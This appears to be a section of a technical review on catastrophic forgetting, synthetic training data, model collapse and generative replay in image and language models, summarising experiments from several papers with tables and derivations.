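*When Synthetic Data Hurts* (Murtaza, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports catastrophic forgetting in a model that finds "skills" for AI agents. A skill is a short written procedure, such as how to read a PDF. The model searches a catalogue of 34,396 skills by converting tasks and skills into lists of numbers, then choosing the skills whose numbers are closest to the task's. Its recall at ten is the share of the correct skills that appear among its first ten choices.

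Of the 13,271 examples in the main training set, only 157 were real tasks. Another 4,256 were paraphrases of real tasks, and 8,858 were new tasks that a language model wrote to require particular skills. The aggressive training used LoRA of rank 16 on many of the model's weight matrices. The gentle training used rank 8 and a quarter of the learning rate, and changed only the attention layers.

Murtaza and colleagues combined gentle training with four penalties, one at a time. A feature anchor kept the numbers for each skill near their old values, and LwF preserved the old model's ranking of candidate skills. The other two were EWC and an L2 penalty. Recall at ten was:

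| | 21 real tasks | 2,414 synthetic tasks | 10 other real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.549 | 0.534 | 0.850 |
| Aggressive, no penalty | 0.507 | 0.577 | 0.650 |
| Gentle, with any of the four penalties | 0.540 | 0.607–0.608 | 0.850 |
| Gentle, no penalty | 0.539 | 0.610 | 0.850 |

The last row, from the paper's own appendix, shows that gentle training explains the recovery, although the paper credits the penalties with preventing forgetting. Removing the penalty changed almost nothing, and recall on the ten real tasks was 0.850 in all three repeated runs. Four quite different penalties scored almost alike because gentle training left little forgetting for them to prevent. The comparison did not include the penalties under aggressive training, where there would have been more forgetting to prevent.

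The feature-anchor penalty was no more useful at a higher LoRA rank. With the low learning rate and a rank of 32, average recall on the ten tasks was 0.817 without the penalty and 0.783 with it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

A test with ten tasks is also very small. The fall from 0.850 to 0.650 came from only three tasks, and the other seven scores did not change. In a sign test, a split at least as uneven as three losses and no wins would occur by chance a quarter of the time ($p=0.25$). The paper's statistical summary instead lists six losses and a fall of 0.400, with $p=0.03$. The two results probably come from different training runs, since two runs at 0.65 and one at 0.45 would give the reported three-run average of 0.583.

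Larger tests make it much less likely that the forgetting was due to chance. In a further experiment, aggressive training lowered recall on all six general search collections. On finance questions, for example, recall fell from 0.476 to 0.365, while the gently trained models with penalties scored between 0.465 and 0.470.

These results don't show that synthetic data cause more forgetting than real data, because the aggressive model was not compared with one trained on the same amount of real data. In a separate experiment, Murtaza and colleagues compared real and synthetic training data by testing the model on 75 real tasks. Recall was 0.604 before fine-tuning, 0.607 after training on real tasks, 0.578 after training on synthetic tasks and 0.586 after training on both. But each real-data run used only about 60 training tasks, compared with 1,669 synthetic ones. The real training tasks also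 came from the same benchmarks as the test tasks, whereas none of the correct skills in the synthetic tasks were correct answers in the test.

Fine-tuning on synthetic tasks did not always reduce performance on real ones. Murtaza and colleagues trained a second model, which reorders a list of candidate skills. Fine-tuning raised the share of real tasks with a correct skill among the model's top five from 0.813 to 0.853, and adding LwF did not change that score.

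### Synthetic data that cause less forgetting

A new training example can be chosen to avoid interference. In the earlier two-weight case, suppose a synthetic example with input (0, 1) and target −1 replaces the real new example. Training then changes only the second weight and ends at (1, −1), which fits both real tasks.

Masarczyk and Tautkute (2020), in *Reducing catastrophic forgetting with learning on synthetic data*, searched for examples like this automatically. Their method has two levels. At the inner level, a classifier with weights $w$ learns from a generator's pictures, one task after another and without replay. At the outer level, the generator's weights $\theta$ change so that the finished classifier does better on real pictures:

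$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\alpha\nabla_w\,\ell\big(w_k;G_\theta(z_k,y_k)\big)$$

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L\big(w_m;x_{\text{real}},y_{\text{real}}\big)$$

Here $G_\theta$ turns random noise $z_k$ and class labels $y_k$ into pictures, and $m$ is the number of inner training steps. The final weights $w_m$ depend on every generated picture, so computing the second gradient requires backpropagating through all $m$ steps. This gradient indicates how to change the generator so that the next classifier makes fewer mistakes. Each repetition uses a new classifier and a random order of tasks, so the pictures cannot become specialized to one order.

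The experiment split the MNIST digits into five pairs. The generator made 250 pictures per digit, and the classifier trained for five steps on each pair. When tested on real digits, it forgot much less than a classifier trained on real ones. The generated pictures, which had been optimised, looked like abstract blobs rather than digits. Training for more steps per task lowered accuracy with both kinds of data, but less with the generated pictures.

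Masarczyk and Tautkute included a control in the same experiment that comes close to the fair test. They trained an ordinary GAN to imitate the digits, then used its pictures in place of real ones while keeping the network and training settings the same. The results were almost identical to those with real digits, so synthetic data do not necessarily increase forgetting.

The optimised pictures are more a proof of concept than a practical remedy. The generator needed real examples from all five tasks before the classifier learned the first one, but in continual learning the later tasks are usually unknown. It is also unclear whether the method would work on anything much harder than digits.

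### Which properties of the data matter

Low diversity is the best-supported cause of poor results. Seo and colleagues increased diversity by asking a language model for less repetitive prompts and selecting pictures from several image generators. With a pretrained network, the two changes together raised final accuracy from 56.9% to 72.5% on photographs and from 27.1% to 41.3% on the other styles. Taking equal numbers of pictures from each generator was not enough. In a test with a different network, this gave 50.0% accuracy on photographs, slightly below the 51.6% from a single generator.

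These are final accuracies, so they could reflect better learning rather than less forgetting. Wang and colleagues measured forgetting more directly. At 95% contamination, using five generators instead of one lowered relative forgetting from 30.9% to 28.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 30.1% to 26.9% on CIFAR-10. Neither reduction is larger than the variation between runs, and the five generators also differed in image quality.

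Poor coverage of the skills in the training data is a plausible cause of forgetting in the skill-retrieval study. Only 140 of the 26,947 eligible skills, or 0.52%, appeared as a correct answer in the main training set. The model could improve on those skills while getting worse at finding the rest. But Murtaza and colleagues did not vary coverage independently of other factors, so its effect is unknown.

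Label errors could also explain some of the lower recall in the comparison of real and synthetic tasks. Many of the synthetic tasks' labels were probably wrong, because they depended partly on random draws. A language model wrote each task around one skill, and a search found several similar skills. Each skill then received a random score, based on patterns in the real data, and counted as correct if the score met a threshold. This marked 4,122 of the 6,342 most similar skills as correct, but excluded 338 of the 1,669 skills that the tasks were written around.

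When a model forgets more after training on synthetic data, it is hard to tell whether the cause is that the data are synthetic or that they differ more from the old data. *Foundation vs. Specialized Models* (2025) found that forecasting models forgot more when they learned a sequence of artificial signals than when they learned real energy data. The researchers had deliberately given the artificial signals very different frequencies, and they attribute the extra forgetting to those abrupt changes. Real signals that differed as much might have caused just as much forgetting.

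Even synthetic datasets made from the same source can cause different amounts of forgetting. *SPA* (2026) compared several ways of turning documents into training text for a language model, and deliberately left out replay. After training on a large set of this text, the model scored lower on general benchmarks with every method, but its scores fell least with the paper's own method. The comparison does not show which difference between the texts was responsible. None of these experiments changed only coverage, label errors or distance and then measured forgetting on real data, so the separate effect of each remains untested.

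## What happens when generated data are reused over many rounds?

In generative replay, errors can build up over many rounds, because each generator learns the old tasks from its predecessor's samples. By the time the network trains on task 5, its replayed examples of task 1 have passed through four generators, while those of task 4 have passed through only one. If a generator blurs or omits part of an old task's data, the next one has no real examples of that task to correct the error.

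### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The simplest generator is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean and a variance. Draw $n$ samples from it, fit a new Gaussian to them, draw $n$ samples from the new one, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2$$

This measures distances from the samples' own mean $\bar x$, which fits them better than the true mean does, so the estimate is slightly too small on average. The expected variance after $t$ rounds is

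$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 samples per round, about 61% of the variance remains after 50 rounds and 37% after 100.

The mean also drifts, and its expected squared drift equals the expected loss of variance. After 100 rounds, each is 63% of the original variance. The last generator therefore tends to produce a narrow range of samples around the wrong mean.

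Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias but does not prevent the collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor. If the variance is equally likely to rise or fall by 50% each round, its expected value stays the same, but one rise and one fall leave it at 75% of its starting value. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up while the variance shrinks in most runs.

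They also prove that, with this corrected estimate, the expected squared distance from the original Gaussian grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the drifting mean causes this growth, not the shrinking variance. With maximum likelihood, the mean's expected squared drift never exceeds the original variance.

Rare cases can vanish in a single round. If one flower in 100 is an orchid, a batch of 100 samples has a 37% chance of containing no orchids. A generator that only copies the frequencies in its training data would never produce an orchid after training on such a batch. If each new generator is trained only on the previous one's output, eventually only one kind of flower remains.

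These losses are small when the batches are large. With 5,000 samples per round, the Gaussian would keep 99.6% of its expected variance after 20 rounds. But Shumailov and colleagues list two sources of error that more samples do not remove. The model may be unable to represent the data, and training may not find the best version the model can represent. If each generator loses 20% of the remaining variation in the old images, 41% is left after four generators.

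### Collapse and forgetting can occur together

Shumailov and colleagues call this process model collapse. At first the model loses rare cases, and later its outputs barely resemble the original data and often vary much less. This can happen without a new task, as it does when the Gaussian learns only from its own samples. It therefore differs from catastrophic forgetting, which the early experiments with sums produced without any generated data. Generative replay can suffer from both, because the generator relearns old tasks from flawed samples while it learns a new one.

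In their August 2026 review, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu associate catastrophic forgetting mainly with classifiers and model collapse with generative models. They are right that the causes differ, but the split by model type is too sharp. Image generators and language models also forget old tasks when they learn new ones, and a classifier trained on a collapsed generator's images is damaged too.

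The supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* compares model collapse to continual learning without separate tasks, where the data change gradually. The difference is that in model collapse, the model's own outputs cause the change.

### Flower generators retrained on their own pictures

Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025), in *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, studied collapse in image generators. They first give a general argument about models trained by maximum likelihood. Let $\theta$ be the weights learned from real data, and $\hat\theta$ the weights learned after generated data replace the real dataset $D_1$. The bias is the expected change in the log probability of the real data:

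$$\text{bias}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\ln\frac{p_{\hat\theta}(D_1)}{p_\theta(D_1)}\right]$$

Suppose half the real pictures show roses and half show orchids, and the original model assigns each picture a probability of 0.01. After training on generated data, the model still assigns 0.01 to each rose picture but only 0.0001 to each orchid picture. The log probability stays the same for roses and falls by 4.6 for orchids, so the bias averages −2.3 per picture. The variance of the log probabilities rises from 0 to 5.3, which makes the average score from a small set of real pictures less reliable.

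The variance rises in this example because the model lost orchids but not roses. If both probabilities had fallen to 0.0001, the bias would have doubled, but the variance would have stayed at zero. The formulas also cover only one replacement, so they do not prove that the damage must grow with every round. Zverev and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is inevitable therefore depends on more than this argument.

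Their main experiment used Flower102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower. They trained a diffusion model and a GAN on the real photographs, had each generate a new set of the same size, and continued training each model only on its own generated images. They repeated this for several stages. They also trained a second version of each model that could generate images of a requested kind of flower.

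The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. The FID between the generated flowers and the original photographs rose over the stages until the flowers were about as far from the photographs as CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles are. A different measure, which compares whole datasets, stayed stable for the GANs even though the quality of their pictures fell.

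A more practical test was to train a new classifier on each stage's generated pictures and test it on real flowers. Within a few stages, accuracy fell almost to chance, about 1% for 102 classes. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't give exact figures for each round. The match between pictures and labels deteriorated faster than the pictures themselves, so the generators could apparently still produce flowers, but not the kind requested.

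The generators in the flower test received no real data after the first stage. The same is true of an old task in generative replay, but replay also adds real examples of a new task at every stage. These examples could help the generator keep general skills, such as drawing sharp edges, or they could cause forgetting of a kind that the flower test leaves out. The test therefore shows that repeated reuse can ruin a generator, but not how quickly a replay system would fail.

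### A replay loop with real new tasks

Masip, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation*, trained a diffusion model on a sequence of tasks, replaying pictures of the old classes that the model had generated itself. They split Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, into five tasks of two classes each, and did the same with CIFAR-10.

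A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a picture and teaches the model to predict that noise from the noisy picture $x_t$. Ordinary replay does this with pictures from the old model, using the loss

$$L_{\text{replay}}=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t)\|^2$$

If the old model draws a blurry shirt, this loss teaches the new model to recover the same blurry shirt. After a few tasks, the generator still drew the outlines of old T-shirts but had lost most of their detail.

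Masip and colleagues' remedy, generative distillation, copies the old model's prediction instead:

$$L_{\text{distil}}=\|\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t)-\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t)\|^2$$

Even when the shirt is blurry, the old model's prediction can still contain what it learned about sharper ones. On Fashion-MNIST, distillation lowered the final FID from 211.8 to 23.5. The table also gives the KL divergence between the true mix of classes and the mix the generator drew, and the accuracy of a classifier trained with its replayed pictures:

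| | Class-mix divergence, clothing | Classifier accuracy, clothing (%) | Classifier accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task only | 4.82 | 17 | 19 |
| Generative replay | 3.39 | 50 | 26 |
| Generative distillation | 0.25 | 72 | 31 |
| All data together | 0.08 | 92 | 77 |

The first row shows catastrophic forgetting in a generative model that was not trained on any generated data. In the second row, forgetting and accumulated errors may both contribute, and the experiment does not separate them.

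The setup put ordinary replay at a disadvantage. To save time, the old model generated each clothing image in only two denoising steps, so the images were poor from the start. Using up to 100 steps helped, but replay still did worse than distillation. Surprisingly, copying the old model's predictions on pure noise also worked better than ordinary replay, though the generator then produced too many images of the newest classes. The flawed targets in ordinary replay therefore seem to have caused much of the damage. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* combines generative distillation with a form of EWC.

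### Replacing old data or adding to them

Shumailov and colleagues studied what happens when generated data replace real data. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and used it to generate a training set for the next model. They repeated this for nine generations and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Fine-tuning on real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. In later generations trained without the original data, perplexity was 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, it worsened only slightly, although these models trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

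Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that new data usually add to old data instead of replacing them. They trained a series of small language models from scratch on children's stories. Test loss rose when each generated dataset replaced the last, but stayed level or fell when they added the generated datasets to the original.

They explain the difference with a linear model. Each round generates answers from the latest fitted model and adds fresh noise. If the new data replace the old, the errors from every round add up in full. If the data accumulate, round $i$ supplies only $1/i$ of the dataset, so its noise adds only $1/i^2$ to the squared error:

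$$\text{error}_{\text{replace}}=C\,n,\qquad \text{error}_{\text{accumulate}}=C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\leq C\,\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

Here $n$ is the number of rounds, and $C$ is the error after training on the real data alone. A third option replaces all the old data with a generated dataset that grows each round. In multiples of $C$, the errors are:

| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
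|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Using a larger dataset each round slows the damage, but only keeping the data from all earlier rounds puts a limit on it. Shumailov and colleagues similarly found, in the supplement to their paper, that their Gaussian estimates became steadier when each fit used all the data so far.

Accumulating data worked less well in face generators, where test error still rose slowly and the pictures lost details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment, with a different design and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly even as data accumulated.

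The dispute is partly about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the accumulation paper, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one experiment, the FID of a face generator doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because FID had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence against collapse because FID had stopped rising.

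Accumulation avoids collapse by Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition but not by the one in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), which counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of real data. In the linear model, 100 batches of real data would bring the error down to about 0.01, compared with 1.6 for accumulated data.

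In other recent work, the severity of the damage depends on the setup. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, but also reports the criticism that many catastrophic scenarios are unrealistic. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a diffusion model stayed stable when 90% of each round's data were new and real. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that truncation error alone can cause a growing drift, even when each round includes new real data. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), accumulating data and replacing it can have very different results, but even accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

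A continual learner that stores no past data is much closer to the replacement setting. It may receive plenty of real data for each new task, but for an old task it has only samples from the latest generator. The reassuring results about accumulation assume that the original data remain available, and generative replay is designed to work without them.

Some training loops pass on only the generated data and restart each model from the same base, while others also pass on the weights. *SIGMA* (2026) builds this difference into its experiments. Shumailov and colleagues restarted from a base model, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues started their language models from scratch. A replay generator usually starts from its predecessor's weights, which may preserve knowledge missing from the samples but can also carry damage forward.

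### Ways to limit the damage

In the Gaussian example, if 10 of the 100 samples in each round are new real data, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its original value instead of falling to zero. With just one new real sample per round, it settles at about 66%.

A continual learner usually has to reuse the same stored examples, which help less than new ones. With the same 10 real examples in every round, the expected variance settles at about 86%. With a single stored example, it still falls to zero, because the curve shrinks onto that example. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference, but if the data are stored, that 1% must include enough different examples. Shumailov and colleagues drew a new random 10% of the original data for each generation, which would require a continual learner to keep the whole dataset.

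Xie and Hu suggest limiting the share of synthetic data according to risk, such as to 10% for medical or legal reasoning and 60% to 90% for low-risk creative work. They cite no experiments for these figures. They also recommend returning to an earlier saved model if diversity falls. For a continual learner, that could also erase what it learned from the latest task.

Filtering can remove bad samples, but it can also speed up collapse. Suppose a filter discards every sample more than two standard deviations from the mean, or about 5%. Even with unlimited samples, each round then reduces the variance to 77% of its previous value, leaving only 8% after ten rounds. Choosing only likely outputs has a similar effect, including when a language model trains repeatedly on its own answers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error grew faster when their models sampled text at a lower temperature,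 which favours likely words. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which also favours likely text and may have contributed to the collapse.

A filter is safer if it uses outside information to check for a specific fault, as the robotics researchers did by running generated actions in a simulator. Removing pictures only because they look unusual would discard genuine rare cases along with mistakes.

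The most direct way to stop the loop is to keep generating each task's samples with the generator that learned the task from real data. The samples then stay one generation away from the real examples, however many tasks follow. In the Gaussian example, the expected variance would stay at 99%. Saving a set of samples from that generator has much the same effect, and the robotics researchers did this with their rollouts.

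Saving a full generator for every task can take a lot of storage. *Lifelong Learning in StyleGAN through Latent Subspaces* reduces the storage needed by giving each task a small set of its own parameters within a shared image generator. Later tasks do not change those parameters, so the generator does not forget how to produce images for earlier tasks.

A fixed generator keeps its original faults, however. Zverev and colleagues tested GAN Memory, which also keeps separate parameters for each task, on six groups of flowers. Classifiers trained on its pictures still represented real flowers very differently from generated ones. Zverev and colleagues found a similar gap in DDGR, a replay method that uses a diffusion model. A linear classifier could tell real pictures from generated ones with at least 99.9% accuracy after every task, including the first, when the generator had trained only on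 real pictures. Training the generator only on real pictures would not close that gap, so a classifier could still learn the misleading shortcut that DREAM tries to remove.

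## Can a language model prevent forgetting by training on its own text?

In many experiments, a language model can prevent most forgetting by training on its own text, as long as that text covers the abilities worth keeping and the model has room for new material. Language models suit generative replay because they need no separate generator. An image classifier cannot generate images, so replaying them takes a second network, which can also forget. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. It can generate new text, similar to the text it learned from, by repeatedly sampling a token from those predictions and adding it to the text.

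### One model as learner and generator

Sun, Ho and Lee (2019), in *LAMOL*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, on its own text to prevent forgetting. They wrote every task as a context, a question and an answer. The model learned to predict the answer from the context and question, and to write whole examples from scratch after a special marker. Before each new task, it wrote examples of the old tasks, then trained on them along with the new examples.

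One test used three tasks: judging sentiment, working out who did what in a sentence, and tracking what a customer wants in a conversation. The table shows the final score averaged over all six task orders. The first column is the number of replayed examples as a percentage of the number of new ones.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| No replay | 39.3 |
| EWC | 47.0 |
| Generated examples, 5% | 74.9 |
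| Generated examples, 20% | 79.7 |
| Real examples, 20% | 81.0 |
| All tasks together | 81.5 |

With a single marker for all tasks, the oldest task gradually disappears from the replay. Suppose the tasks are equally large and the replay ratio is 20%. While learning task 2, the model sees one example of task 1 for every five of task 2, so about a sixth of the examples it then generates belong to task 1. During task 3, replayed examples of task 1 therefore amount to about 3% of the new data. At a replay ratio of 1%, the figure would be about 0.01%. Giving each task its own marker lets the researcher request equal numbers of examples from each. On a sequence of five tasks with 5% replay, this raised the average score from 69.6 to 71.5.

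Larger models can imitate examples in a prompt, so they can write old examples without special training. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, used this ability in three steps:

1. Show the original model two examples of an old task and have it write a new one. The original does this because fine-tuning tends to damage the ability to imitate examples.
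2. Have the latest model, which has learned the task, rewrite the answer.
3. Sort the results into 20 clusters and keep those nearest the centre of each.

They trained Llama-2-7b on five tasks in three different orders and scored its answers by their overlap with reference answers. Average backward transfer was −42.4 without replay, −3.0 when the model replayed a random 10% of the real examples, and −0.8 with self-synthesized rehearsal. The method still needs some examples to imitate, which in these experiments were 1% of the real data. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) object in *Self-Evolving Pseudo-Rehearsal for Catastrophic Forgetting with Task Similarity in LLMs* that such methods often generate samples that match the real tasks poorly.

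### Why training on old samples acts as a KL penalty

*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method with no examples to imitate. The method freezes a copy of the old model, samples text from it, and adds a loss on that text to the loss on the new task. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (Bansal and Sanghavi, 2025) had justified a similar method with the same short derivation.

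Let $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ be the probability that the old model gives to a whole text $x$, and $p_\theta(x)$ the probability from the model in training. Each is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the text. The KL divergence from old to new is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{old}}}\big[\ln p_{\text{old}}(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{old}}}\big[-\ln p_\theta(x)\big]$$

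The first term does not depend on the new weights because the old model is frozen. The second is the ordinary next-token loss, averaged over text the old model wrote. Training on that text therefore has the same average gradient as a KL penalty on changes in the model's outputs.

The researcher can also calculate the full penalty at each position by comparing the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. This gives the same gradient on average but with less noise. Suppose the old model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and the new model gives each 0.5. The gradient of the full penalty with respect to the score for "cat" is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. With sampled text, the gradient is −0.5 when the sampled token is "cat", which happens 90% of the time, and +0.5 when it is "dog", so the average is also −0.4.

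When the new model has not changed at all, the full penalty has a gradient of zero, but sampled text still pushes the score for "cat" up with a strength of 0.1 most of the time and down with a strength of 0.9 the rest of the time. These pushes cancel out only over many samples. The full penalty takes more compute, because the old model has to process the replayed text during training to supply its probabilities.

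### From toy tasks to web text

Marek and colleagues first trained a model with two million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000 (keeping only the last three digits of the sum). Without replay, the model completely forgot the earlier tasks. When it replayed its own samples, it forgot nothing. The samples looked exactly like the original training data, so this was an easy case for a generator.

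In a harder test, a model with 205 million parameters trained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and then on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it the mathematics well but made it worse at predicting web text. With LoRA, it learned less mathematics and forgot more than with ordinary fine-tuning. The model forgot least with the full KL penalty, and it mattered little whether the penalty used real web text or the model's own samples. Next-token loss on replayed text was almost as effective at reducing forgetting.

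In these experiments, each sample began with a marker for the dataset it should imitate, much like the task markers in LAMOL. Marek and colleagues explain that without one, the model would have no indication of which kind of text to produce.

### Sampling from a chat model

Chat models may be poor at inventing the prompts that replay would need, because their developers usually train them to write the assistant's replies but not the user's messages. Marek and colleagues got around this by prompting the model with only a start token, which marks the beginning of a text. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct then wrote documents like those from its original training, including the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

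They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this accuracy, but a KL penalty on the model's own samples almost entirely prevented the drop.

Llama's original training data are not public, so the researchers also tried data from OLMo 3, an open model. A KL penalty on this text worked as well as one on Llama's own samples. However, training on the same text with next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay.

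This is probably because next-token loss trains Llama to match the text, while the KL penalty trains it to match the original Llama's predictions on that text. Suppose the OLMo data continue a certain phrase with "cat" half the time, while the original Llama gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. Next-token loss pulls Llama towards 0.5, further changing its old behaviour, whereas the KL penalty keeps the probability at 0.9.

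Bansal and Sanghavi found that even a model's own training data can be a poor choice for next-token replay. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B on mathematics problems, using equal numbers of new and replayed examples:

| | General tests | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.5 | 1.6 |
| No replay | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| Real pretraining data | 24.7 | 15.1 |
| Samples from a start token | 27.4 | 26.0 |

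They suggest that real web text is noisier than text the model generates. This result conflicts with the small difference that Marek and colleagues found between real and generated text, although the models, data and replay settings all differed. Results for LoRA also conflict. In Bansal and Sanghavi's experiment, LoRA kept the general score at 28.2, well above ordinary fine-tuning, but reached only 20.2 in mathematics.

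### Start-token samples miss part of a chat model's behaviour

The multiple-choice tests in the Verilog experiment could have missed some forgetting. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) fine-tuned three chat models of about four billion parameters on short answers to factual questions. Accuracy on MMLU, scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, fell by only 0.4 points on average, but accuracy fell by 35 points on four tests where the model had to write its answer. The models had begun to answer everything briefly. On a test of following instructions, the typical response shrank from 190 words to 20.

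Shi and colleagues then compared several kinds of replay. For one, each model answered 9,600 general instructions before fine-tuning and replayed its own answers. The results, averaged over the three models and two subject areas, were:

| Replayed text | Average fall on five general tests (points) | Gain on new facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| Start-token samples, full KL penalty | 9.2 | 15.6 |
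| The instruction dataset's answers, next-token loss | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| The model's own answers, next-token loss | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| The model's own answers, full KL penalty | 2.4 | 15.5 |

Start-token samples prevented about two thirds of the forgetting. They contain documents rather than conversations, so they only weakly constrain how the model answers a user. The dataset's answers were in the right format, but someone else had written them, and learning to imitate them changed the model in another way. The full KL penalty was only slightly better than next-token loss here. Marek and colleagues found a larger difference on Llama's own samples and attribute it to small batches, which average out less of the noise.

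The start-token comparison used Shi and colleagues' training settings, so it is not a full test of the method from *Forgetting in Language Models*. The general instructions also covered the same kinds of ability as the tests, such as mathematics and code. Other abilities, such as refusing harmful requests, may have been less well protected.

A chat model may even be able to write the instructions itself. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it wrote 100,000 instructions, many of them about code, mathematics and reasoning. They mixed these instructions and the model's own answers into fine-tuning on medical questions. The average score on four general tests fell from 39.0 to 38.8. With each of eight public instruction datasets instead,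 the average was between 35.9 and 38.8. The largest differences were in difficult mathematics, where the score fell from 23.3 to 23.1 with the model's own data and to as low as 15.4 with a public dataset.

### A full model has to trade old for new

Replay trains the model on what it should keep, but the model also needs capacity for the new material. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store about two to four bits per parameter. A model with six million parameters could then hold at most about three megabytes, far less than the information in a large body of text.

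They trained two models of this size, mainly on English. One was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, close to the usual recommendation for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute. The other was trained on 17,000 per parameter, or about 100 billion in total. Both then trained on Spanish with a KL penalty on their own samples. The first model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and the strength of the penalty determined the balance between the two.

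The lightly trained model also started with less knowledge of English, so it had less to forget. Another experiment avoids this problem by comparing models of different sizes that had all reached the same pretraining loss, and the larger ones still forgot less. When the penalty was strong, small or heavily trained models could not reach the target loss on Spanish even after 100 passes through the data.

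Developers often train small models for a very long time, sometimes on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheap to run. Such models may have little spare capacity, and better replay would not add any. But in most of the experiments, replay reduced forgetting much more than using a larger model did. Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from model size and training length rather than measuring it directly.

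### Replay allows a higher learning rate

Lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning also reduces forgetting, as it did in the experiment with agent skills. Marek and colleagues trained six-million-parameter models on Spanish until each reached a fixed loss. Lower learning rates preserved more English, but below a certain rate, halving it doubled the number of steps without preserving any more. A high learning rate during pretraining also reduced later forgetting.

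With replay in every batch, the model could be trained at a high learning rate, reach the same Spanish loss much sooner and still keep its English. So although replay adds computation to each step, it can reduce total training time. This result comes from very small models. Most of the experiments in *Forgetting in Language Models* used models with at most 46 million parameters, and only the Verilog test reached a billion. Most also involved a single new task, so they provide little evidence about errors that build up over many rounds of replay.

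### Old prompts with fresh answers

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested a longer sequence of eight tasks, including summarising meetings, completing Python code and simplifying German news. On-policy data are outputs sampled from the current version of the model. Their method keeps prompts from the old tasks, and after each task it does the following:

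1. Have the latest model answer the old prompts.
2. Score each answer with the task's own measure, such as whether it matches the correct label.
3. Keep the highest-scoring answers and mix them into the training data for the next task.

The replay budget is the number of replayed examples as a percentage of the new ones. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the results were:

| Replay | Budget | Final accuracy (%) | Backward transfer |
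|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.02 | −13.93 |
| Original answers | 1% | 62.57 | −4.27 |
| Fresh answers, highest scores | 1% | 65.45 | −2.29 |
| Original answers | 10% | 66.08 | −1.37 |
| Fresh answers, highest scores | 10% | 65.92 | −0.65 |
| Fresh answers, lowest scores | 10% | 65.01 | −3.47 |

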